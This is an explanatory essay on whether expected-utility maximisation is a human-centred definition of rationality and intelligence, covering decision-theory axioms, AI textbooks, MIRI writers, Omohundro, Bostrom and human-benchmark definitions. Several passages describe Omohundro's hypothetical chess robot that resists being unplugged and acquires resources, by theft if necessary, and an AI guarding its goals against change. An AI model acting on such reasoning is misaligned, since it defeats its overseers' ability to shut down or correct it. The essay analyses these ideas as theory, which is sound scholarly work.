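# Is expected-utility maximisation a human-centred standard of rationality?

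## What the standard says and what "human-centred" could mean

Expected-utility maximisation is a standard of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent meets it by choosing the option with the highest total utility across its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Philosophers, economists and statisticians gave the standard its modern form between the 1920s and the 1950s, mostly with human choosers in mind. AI researchers later adopted it as a definition of a rational or intelligent machine. Many of them hold that it rests on fewer assumptions about human beings than any rival definition, since its formula has no term for human feelings, goals or skills. Critics answer that the maximiser is an idealised human, modelled on the economic actor.

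### Agents, outcomes and lotteries

An agent is whatever does the choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the word for an entity, "usually an individual person", that can deliberate and act. AI researchers also apply it to robots and programs. An outcome is a way things may turn out that the agent cares about, and to have a preference is to rank one thing above another. Agents seldom control outcomes completely, so decision theorists describe their options as lotteries. A lottery is any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, such as sending a parcel by an unreliable courier.

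A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the act, and U(*o*) is its utility. The rule is to choose the act for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without an umbrella has 10. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, while leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and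 carrying it has 4, so the walker should leave it at home. The calculation therefore needs to know how far apart the outcomes are as well as how they rank, and someone has to explain where that information comes from.

The classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to measure pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists today mostly treat it as a measure of preference, so they must derive precise numbers from comparisons alone.

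### Four axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, showed in 1944 how to do it. They began with an agent's preferences among lotteries and asked what those preferences must be like for the formula to fit them. Their answer has four axioms, given here in the version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an article on rivals to the theory:

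- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. If this holds in both directions, the agent is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then it finds L at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then there is some probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between M for certain and a gamble that gives L with probability *p* and N otherwise.
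- Independence: if the agent mixes L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, its preference between the two mixtures matches its preference between L and M.

Completeness is a stronger condition than it looks. Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates it with two candidates for office. A voter who has studied both and finds them equally suited is indifferent, but a voter who knows nothing about either has no preference at all, not even indifference, and completeness rules this out. How much this matters depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with patterns of choice, which makes completeness automatic, because an agent facing two options must do something. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent can easily lack a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy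 gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, which an agent may be unable to rank.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which an agent with intransitive preferences accepts each trade in a series that leaves it with a sure loss. People tend to resist continuity when one of the outcomes is death. Many say that no chance of winning $10 would be worth any risk to their lives, yet the same people will risk crossing a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill. Independence amounts to ignoring whatever two options have in common when choosing between them.

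Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A theorem that links axioms about preference to expected-utility maximisation in this way is called a representation theorem.

A simple example shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. Someone sending a parcel prefers A, arrival today, to B, arrival tomorrow, and prefers B to C, a lost parcel. By continuity, the sender is indifferent between B for certain and some gamble between A and C. Suppose that gamble is a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If we set U(A) = 1 and U(C) = 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since the sender is indifferent between the gamble and B, U(B) = 0.7.

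With that number, we can work out what the sender should choose in cases they have never considered. Suppose a motorbike courier delivers today with probability 60% and otherwise loses the parcel. A van courier delivers today with probability 20%, delivers tomorrow with probability 60%, and loses the parcel with probability 20%. The motorbike's expected utility is 0.6 and the van's is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.62, so the sender should choose the van.

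The axioms justify this arithmetic. The sender is indifferent between B and the 70–30 gamble, so by independence the gamble can replace the van's 60% chance of B without making the van any better or worse. The van then has a 62% chance of A and a 38% chance of C, against 60% and 40% for the motorbike. Both options now lead only to A or C, and the van has the better odds. A sender with the same ranking who was indifferent at 60% instead would have U(B) = 0.6, would value the van at 0.56, and should take the motorbike.

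The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary. With U(A) = 5 and U(C) = 1, U(B) becomes 3.8 and the van still has the higher expected utility, 3.48 to 3.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this freedom to that between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which record the same temperatures with different zeros and units. So a utility of 0.7 has no meaning by itself, and nobody can compare two agents' utilities without further assumptions. Two senders may have identical preferences, and hence identical utility functions, even though one is overjoyed when the parcel arrives today and the other is barely relieved. Nor can anyone infer from a machine's utility function that the machine feels anything.

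### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem has no bearing on what an agent should want. A person who prefers giving money to charity over lavish dinners can satisfy the axioms, as can a person who would die to save a child, or an agent that prefers parcels to go missing. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that expected-utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but does not prescribe anyone's ends. For this reason, many philosophers read it as a theory of instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing means to one's ends, whatever they are.

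The theorem by itself is not a reason to maximise anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two premises that an argument for the standard must add. Philosophers contest both. The first is that the axioms really are requirements of rationality. The second is that an agent whose preferences fit the formula really has the corresponding beliefs and utilities. On the as-if reading, a utility function describes a pattern in an agent's choices and need not exist inside the agent, so people who hold that reading reject the second premise.

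Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries also have stated probabilities, which most real decisions lack. Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, addressed this with seven postulates about preferences among acts, where an act yields an outcome in each possible state of the world. If an agent's preferences satisfy the postulates, they determine both a utility function and a single set of subjective probabilities. For example, an agent that would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine considers rain more likely.

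### A norm, a definition and a prediction

Writers on AI do at least three things with this theory, and they do not always mark the change from one to another.

Some use expected-utility theory as a norm for choice. Thoma distinguishes two uses of such a norm, guiding an agent who is making a decision and judging an action from outside. An action can meet the standard for judging even if the agent never calculated an expected utility. The theory may work well for judging actions but poorly for guiding them if most agents estimate their expected utilities badly and would do better with simple rules of thumb.

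Others use expected-utility maximisation as a definition of intelligence, or of the rational agent that AI research aims to build. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) calls Savage's version of the theory the "de facto theory of rationality" in artificial intelligence. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) describes a well-known classification from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which sorts the field's goals along two lines: human versus rational, and reasoning versus behaviour. The maximiser belongs under rational behaviour because it acts to get the best expected outcome, by whatever internal process. This scheme treats "human" and "rational" as separate categories, so anyone who adopts it has already granted part of what the critics dispute.

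Taken literally, the definition would exclude almost every agent. Ortega and colleagues point out that nobody can feasibly compute the policy it prescribes outside restricted classes of problems. An agent facing a million unstructured options would have to check every one to be sure of finding the best. AI theorists have therefore proposed weaker versions. Bounded optimality, for example, asks an agent to do at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources. These versions keep maximisation as the ideal but change the set of things the agent chooses from.

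The theory's third use is to predict how capable AI will behave. Hibbard defines a mathematical agent that keeps a history of its actions and observations, estimates the probability of each next observation, and assigns a utility to every possible history. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest expected total utility, with later utilities counting for less than earlier ones. In 2015 nobody could build a machine more intelligent than a person, so Hibbard proposed studying this agent instead, to find harmful behaviour before such machines existed. The method is useful only to the extent that the systems engineers eventually build resemble this agent. Whether they will is an empirical question, and the theorem cannot be used to answer it.

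The evidence on human choice is a reason to keep these uses apart. Economists have long used expected utility to predict what people will choose, but the predictions are wrong in many real situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this does not settle whether people should choose that way. If a laboratory built a very capable system that did not behave like a maximiser, that would count against the prediction, but a defender of the norm could reply that the system had room to improve.

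### Anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism

"Human-centred" can mean anthropomorphic or anthropocentric. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as emotions or motives, to something that may lack them. Anthropocentrism means using human beings as the standard, for example by scoring intelligence against human abilities. Someone who thinks a chess program is gloating over its win makes the error of anthropomorphism. An examiner who gives the program an IQ test while assuming it has no inner life is being anthropocentric but not anthropomorphic.

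Expected-utility maximisation could be human-centred in either sense. Whether it is anthropomorphic depends largely on how we read "utility" and "preference". If utility were pleasure, as Bentham thought, calling a machine a utility maximiser would imply that it can feel pleasure. Defining utility in terms of preferences removes that implication but may still attribute a mind to the machine, because most philosophers take preferences to be judgements, and judgements are states of mind. We can avoid assumptions about minds by following the economists and counting only choices, but this explains less about why the agent chose as it did.

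The charge of anthropocentrism concerns where the axioms came from. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi find that AI researchers have often adapted their definitions of rationality from economics, philosophy and psychology, where the subject was human beings. Savage's book has a section near the start headed "The person". This is evidence of the standard's origin, but it doesn't show that the standard fits only people. Arithmetic also began with people counting things. The critics need to identify a feature of the maximiser that makes sense for a human chooser, or for an economist's picture of one, but that there is no good reason to apply to other kinds of agent.

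Such a critic would object to each of the three uses for a different reason. They would say that the norm rests on axioms that record what educated people find reasonable on reflection, that the definition excludes some non-human intelligence, and that the prediction assumes machines will want what a firm or a consumer wants.

Defenders' claim that the standard is minimally anthropomorphic means only that it involves fewer human assumptions than its rivals. It may still involve several. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory a "minimal account of rationality" in a different sense: it sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.) The two most important kinds of rival are behavioural definitions, which identify intelligence by outward conduct, usually by its likeness to human conduct, and capability-based definitions, which identify it by what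 a system can achieve over a stated set of tasks or environments. To refute the defenders' claim, a critic who finds a human assumption in the maximiser must also name a definition that makes fewer such assumptions.

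## The case that the standard assumes little about human beings

Defenders of the standard often begin by comparing it with the alternatives, as Russell and Norvig do in their textbook. Their two distinctions, between human and rational and between thought and behaviour, give four research programmes:

- Human behaviour: build a machine that a questioner cannot tell from a person in a written conversation, the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950.
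- Human thought: build a program that reasons as people do. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon compared the steps of their General Problem Solver with those of human subjects working on the same problems.
- Rational thought: build a machine that draws correct inferences, using logic or, where knowledge is uncertain, probability theory.
- Rational behaviour: build an agent that acts to get the best expected outcome.

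Russell and Norvig choose rational behaviour over copying people and over rational thought. They note that engineers learned to fly when they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics, and that nobody defines the goal of aeronautics as building machines that pass for birds. They also argue that inference is only one way of acting well, since someone who touches a hot stove does better to recoil at once than to deliberate.

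*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* calls the standard of rationality "mathematically well defined and completely general". Because the standard is well defined, researchers can state a problem exactly and sometimes derive a design that provably solves it. Human behaviour doesn't allow this, because it is just the sum of what people do, and it suits one particular environment. Control theory and statistics use the same structure as the standard, which supports the claim that it is general. A controller minimises a cost, and a decision rule minimises a loss. A decision rule has no feelings or ambitions, so the structure doesn't depend on having them. But people build controllers and decision rules for their own purposes, so the success of these tools is weaker evidence about a system that nobody designed to serve a stated purpose.

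The standard also does not assume that the best option is the most profitable one. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that most people do not maximise expected money, since they would rather have $1,000,000 for certain than a gamble with the same average payoff. A utility function can represent that caution by giving the second million less value than the first.

One of Russell and Norvig's two reservations about their own standard is that perfect rationality takes too much computation in complex environments, though they keep it as a starting point for analysis. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recommends aiming instead for bounded optimality, the best a machine can do with its computing power, and starting with very restricted machines and environments. Bounded optimality is no more human a standard, because the limits it takes into account are those of the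 machine's hardware.

Russell and Norvig's other reservation is that the standard takes a complete objective as given, which suits chess better than driving. A car designed only to be safe would stay in the garage, so its designers must also decide how much risk a journey is worth and how much the car may annoy other drivers. Russell and Norvig think the approach is probably wrong in the long run because people may give a powerful machine the wrong objective. This worry is compatible with the standard being free of human assumptions. It even depends partly on that freedom, because a definition of intelligence that included human values would leave people less to specify.

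### Yudkowsky's optimisation process

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came to a similar view after years of trying and, by his own account, failing to avoid anthropomorphism. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls that in 2002 he already rejected copying the human mind, yet his theory of AI closely resembled his theory of human intelligence. When a reader pointed this out, he answered that engineers would find a completely alien design too hard to understand. He later thought this a poor excuse. Someone who supposes that a flying machine needs feathers doesn't yet understand flight well enough to build the machine in other shapes.

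Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write about something like an "Outcome Pump", an imaginary physical effect that makes a certain event happen by constraining whatever leads up to it. If C must happen, then B must happen before it, and A before that. The pump does not think and did not evolve, but like human intelligence and natural selection, it pushes the future into a small part of the range of things that could have happened. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

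He thought this improved even on defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He wrote that "goal" is "still empathic language", because people who imagine a goal also imagine someone who wants it. They then ask whether the agent's goals are wise, or whether it will realise that its programmers meant something else. These questions sound sensible for an agent with goals but make little sense for an Outcome Pump. The test is useful because it exposes human assumptions that a writer has made without noticing.

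Getting from optimisation to expected utility takes a further step. Natural selection narrows the range of possible futures without predicting them or assigning probabilities. Yudkowsky's intelligent optimiser also has a model linking possible actions to outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes, which are the P and the U of the formula. Abandoning a human-centred picture of optimisation therefore does not by itself lead to expected-utility maximisation. In the comments, where readers argued over whether every mind is an expected-utility maximiser, Yudkowsky wrote that humans are not.

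Other writers at MIRI turned his idea into a definition. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) define machine intelligence as the ability to fulfil goals optimally in a wide variety of environments, and state that this concept "is not anthropomorphic". They prefer "superoptimizer" to "superintelligence" because laypeople associate intelligence with traits such as creativity, self-confidence and honesty. Experts can make the same mistake. J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher, had suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because criminality falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this correlation may depend on human brains and societies, which a machine need not share.

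MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* adds that people usually care about performance, as when they ask whether a machine could replace human workers. A definition based on performance can also put an insect, a thermostat and Einstein on one scale. MIRI counts one agent as more intelligent than another if both are equally good at getting what they prefer but the first uses far fewer resources. Its working definition is therefore "efficient cross-domain optimization".

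This defines intelligence by capability, as success across many environments, like the definition behind Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Expected-utility maximisation is instead a rule for choosing, and an agent that relies on good habits might score well on the measure without following the rule, even approximately. The measure also needs a list of goals and environments to test. MIRI suggests giving more weight to the ones that matter to us, such as doing science rather than painting abstract art. That would make the scale somewhat anthropocentric, although the underlying concept attributes no human traits to the agent.

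### Omohundro's prediction

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour. If he is right, the standard would describe such machines even if their designers knew nothing about it.

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) notes that some people call the rational agent of expected-utility theory *Homo economicus*, or economic man. He finds the name ironic because the theory describes people so poorly that a whole field, behavioural economics, has grown up to study how they actually behave. He expects the theory to describe AI systems much better.

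He starts from the problem that an AI system with a complicated history may not obey the axioms of the classical theorems. He therefore tries to show that disobeying them puts a system at a disadvantage. Every action uses space, time, matter and usable energy, and a system has what he calls a vulnerability if it can lose these resources with no benefit by its own values.

Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, wasting fuel. Similarly, someone with inconsistent beliefs may accept a set of bets on a roulette wheel or a horse race that loses money whatever happens. Omohundro says that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

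A machine with goals has a reason to remove its vulnerabilities, because they could waste resources that would serve those goals. If it can inspect and rewrite itself, it can look for mistakes it has not made yet, whereas evolution only corrects mistakes that animals actually make. Omohundro tells of a bird that took its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Evolution would have removed this habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies the argument to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, provided the repair does not use too many resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects a powerful enough system to come close to the best behaviour possible "for its level of resources".

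*AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's paper, points out that the theorem does not directly imply Omohundro's prediction that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. The theorem shows at most that other agents or the environment can exploit a system that is not a maximiser. Whether a system will meet such a situation, notice the loss and find it worth repairing depends on the system. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, are sympathetic to Omohundro but describe his arguments as mainly philosophical.

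Omohundro's example of a maximiser is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computers and money would help it win, so it also has a reason to acquire them, by theft if necessary. Omohundro compares this robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess and calls its tendencies "drives". The robot would protect itself only because being switched off scores badly on its utility function, so his argument works without the comparison and without assuming that the robot is afraid.

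### Bostrom's narrower "intelligence"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that people sometimes resist by willpower. Filing a tax return helps people achieve many of their goals by keeping them out of trouble, but few would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom therefore speaks of instrumental reasons. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it would help bring about its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake.

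He first argues that people underestimate how varied minds could be. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains had nearly the same structure, and their minds both fall within a tiny region of the space of possible minds. An alien's mind would probably lie well outside that region. Even so, evolution might have given the alien a concern for food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

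To allow for such a mind, Bostrom defines intelligence as something like instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning. This lets him state the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. There are some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

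Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at planning and prediction, and avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning and prediction. He gives the same kind of answer to the objection that a sufficiently rational being would discover moral truths and act on them. Perhaps it would, but a machine could lack whatever faculty this requires and still be very good at achieving its goals.

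Bostrom's argument is good evidence that the definition does not assume human goals. It also leads to predictions that someone picturing a human would be unlikely to make. People tend to value survival for its own sake and may let their values drift. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy but a strong reason to keep its final goals unchanged, since its successors will act on whatever goals they have. Bostrom also allows that a highly capable system could be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires.

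This goes further than a defender of expected utility can easily accept, because the formula needs one quantity to play the role of belief and another to play the role of desire. He defines intelligence without mentioning maximisation, and he says that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain. Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and reject the independence axiom.

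### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares bring these ideas together in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise call anything intelligent if it does the work of intelligence, which they divide into predicting what will happen and steering towards some outcomes rather than others. The stock market predicts company share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, though neither is built like a brain.

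They argue that good predictors tend to agree. Their reasoning begins with how to score a forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue, and earns a score equal to the probability they gave to whatever turns out to be true. Reporting 80% earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which omits the second term). Reporting 100% earns 0.8, so this scoring rule rewards exaggeration. If the score is the logarithm of the probability instead, someone who reports a probability *q* expects to earn

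$$0.8 \ln q + 0.2 \ln(1-q)$$

which is highest when *q* is 0.8. An honest report earns −0.50 on average, and a report of 99% earns −0.93. The logarithm has another advantage. A forecaster who gives 80% to a blue sky, and 90% to dry ground if the sky is blue, gives 72% to both together. Since ln 0.72 = ln 0.8 + ln 0.9, the score is the same whether we ask one question or two. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, no other rule has both properties.

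Forecasts are also all checked against the same world, so two systems that start with the same information and keep getting better at predicting will give more and more weight to the same answers. A program trained to predict the view from a window will predict blue, grey or black skies if the training works, whoever trains it. This convergence doesn't depend on anything about human beings, although somebody still has to decide which questions the system should answer.

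Unlike skilled predictors, agents skilled at steering events towards their goals need not agree. Two opposing generals may be equally good at strategy while pursuing opposite results. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob, so an observer must know what each wanted before judging how well they did. More skill would not settle what either of them should want. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training an AI to be more capable will improve its predictions without necessarily making it aim at what people consider good.

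They cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to support the division. In their summary, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. "Inefficient" roughly means giving something up for nothing or passing up something free. Their summary combines several results, since the beliefs come from Savage's theorem and the link to inefficiency comes from arguments like the money pump, which Omohundro's vulnerabilities resemble.

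Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Aesop's fox, which jumps for some grapes, misses and decides that they were probably sour. A rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for a tiny fee, and the fox refuses. Either the fox wanted the grapes and should have paid, or it didn't and wasted its energy jumping. It has let a failure of steering, missing the grapes, corrupt its prediction of how they taste. A note adds that no "simple, time-independent" utility function represents this behaviour. The qualification is needed because a function that valued the grapes only until the failed jump would fit what the fox does.

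They do not claim that real minds have separate parts for predicting and steering. A physicist who wants to predict the result of an experiment may also have to steer, by planning it, building the apparatus and finding stronger magnets halfway through. They also do not insist on the word "intelligence" and are content for others to define it differently, as some critics would by leaving steering out. They need a name for the ability that they think will make advanced AI dangerous.

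In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a system need not resemble a person or a stereotypical machine. They expect AI to turn out badly, but they reject the prediction that AI systems will take revenge for unpaid labour, because it assumes that machines have human emotions. They also reject the picture of an AI that carries out an instruction like a runaway lawnmower, without understanding what its operators meant, an error they call mechanomorphism. A system good enough at prediction would know what people meant, but might not be steering towards it.

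Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, said that no machine would ever beat him and suggested that intelligence required intuition and imagination. In February 1996 Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in a way that Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the 1997 rematch. Deep Blue found its moves by searching vast numbers of positions and rating them with a fairly simple formula. It lacked a human player's feel for a position and took no pleasure in winning. Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov had imagined a machine as a human player without intuition, so they regard mechanomorphism as another form of anthropomorphism.

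Deep Blue behaved as though it wanted to win, and the as-if reading lets us say this without attributing any desire to it. The example shows that a system can pursue an outcome very effectively without human motives. But IBM's engineers built Deep Blue to win at chess, so its goal was never in doubt. Observers of a system with no stated purpose would have to infer the goal from its behaviour.

### The argument in seven premises

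None of these writers sets out the whole case in one place. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A definition of intelligence should depend on what a system does, and not on what it is made of or whether it feels anything.
2. Probabilities and utilities can describe what a system does without attributing a human-like mind to it.
3. The standard places no limits on what an agent may value, so it covers agents whose goals are nothing like ours.
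4. The standard nevertheless has content, because some behaviour would show that a system is not a maximiser.
5. An agent that departs from the standard wastes resources or opportunities, judged by its own goals.
6. Sufficiently capable systems will tend to remove this waste, and so will come to approximate the standard.
7. Rival definitions of intelligence assume more about human beings.

The conclusion is that expected-utility maximisation is the least human-centred definition of intelligence available.

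Only some of the premises bear directly on that conclusion. Premise 5, about waste, supports the standard as a norm for choice, while premise 6 is a prediction about what capable systems will become. A defender could give up the prediction and keep the definition. But if engineers built a system that outperformed people at almost everything and never came to resemble a maximiser, the definition would count it as unintelligent. That would be hard to reconcile with premise 1, that we should judge systems by what they do.

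Premises 3 and 4 are in tension. The more freedom we have in choosing a utility function, the easier it is to find one that fits any behaviour, including that of Aesop's fox. Defenders can rule out contrived functions by asking for simple ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, but then they need an account of simplicity that does not depend on what seems natural to human beings.

Premise 7 has been argued for the least. Russell and Norvig compare the standard with imitating people and with logical inference, and Muehlhauser and Helm compare theirs with what laypeople mean by "intelligent". These comparisons favour the maximiser, but they leave out definitions that measure what a system can achieve and require nothing of its preferences. MIRI's own working definition is nearly one of these.

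## Definitions that use human behaviour or human abilities as the yardstick

Definitions of intelligence that mention human beings clearly assume more about them than expected-utility maximisation does. Supporters of these definitions think it is honest to mention people, because people are the only clear case of general intelligence that anyone has studied, and testing a machine for it therefore means comparing the machine with them, whether or not the definition mentions them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from human beings as "the only existing example of general intelligence". Its co-authors include Steve Omohundro, who predicted that advanced machines would come to maximise utility. That prediction is compatible with the paper's definition, which measures what machines can do rather than how they choose.

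Pei Wang adds in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that, because people first used "intelligence" to describe human minds, a definition that could not apply to an ordinary person would define something else. Expected-utility maximisation, taken literally, has this fault, since even Yudkowsky says that humans are not expected-utility maximisers. A defender can answer that people meet the standard to some degree, but then needs a way to measure the degree. But Wang says a definition must also leave room for intelligent animals and extraterrestrials, so it cannot depend on traits unique to humans. Wang's own definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", mentions neither human beings nor utilities.

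### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed his test to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought was too vague to discuss because the answer would depend on how people used "machine" and "think". In the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell the machine from the person. The test is anthropocentric because it compares the machine with a person, but it is not anthropomorphic, since typing keeps appearance and voice out of the judgement and the interrogator needs no theory about what goes on inside the machine.

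*What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening of the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, reprints part of a conversation that Turing imagined between an interrogator and a witness. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would suit the first line of Shakespeare's sonnet as well as "a summer's day", and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator may ask about anything, so the witness can't rely on prepared answers for long. According to the textbook, no unintelligent agent could keep this up on arbitrary topics, and intelligence arguably can't be faked the way a film fakes a tsunami, because an agent that acts intelligently is intelligent.

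Turing saw that a machine might fail his imitation game because it thinks very differently from a person. He considered this a strong objection, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. The test can therefore give evidence that a machine is intelligent, but little evidence that it isn't. A machine could even fail because it is too capable, for example by multiplying large numbers instantly, which would show that it isn't human. Defining intelligence as passing the test, so that whatever fails lacks intelligence, goes further than Turing did.

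Russell and Norvig point out that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that can fool pigeons. This is a good argument against making imitation of humans the goal of research, but a weaker one against using comparison with humans as evidence of intelligence. Anyone can tell whether an aircraft flies without comparing it to a bird, but intelligence has no equally obvious sign, which is why Turing needed an interrogator. Expected-utility maximisation does not provide such a sign either, because an observer must first know the system's goal.

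A machine may also fool an interrogator through evasion or charm. The computer scientist Hector Levesque therefore proposed questions with definite answers that people find easy. In one example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in a second version, because "they" advocated violence. The machine must say who "they" are in each version. This test still uses human ability as the standard, but the machine no longer has to pass as human.

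### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues take this approach much further by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test for it with adapted versions of psychological tests for people, and use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide which abilities matter. The theory is based on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, with each group taken as a sign of an underlying ability.

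The definition has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The scores are for two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
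| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning, finding an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotating a shape | 0 | 4 |
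| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models. AI companies had released much stronger models by then, so the 57% is out of date.

Testing abilities separately can reveal weaknesses that a list of difficult tasks would miss. A language model that can process a very long text may work from a complete record of a project, which hides the fact that it has learned nothing lasting from it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". The human comparison is most open to dispute here. A person who had to consult notes to recall yesterday would have a serious impairment, but a machine that searches its notes quickly and accurately may just have a different kind of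 memory. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the workaround takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Researchers could test this claim about performance without comparing the model's memory to a person's.

Other parts of the battery are harder to justify for a machine. One speed test measures how many circles a system can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are specific to English and that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total.

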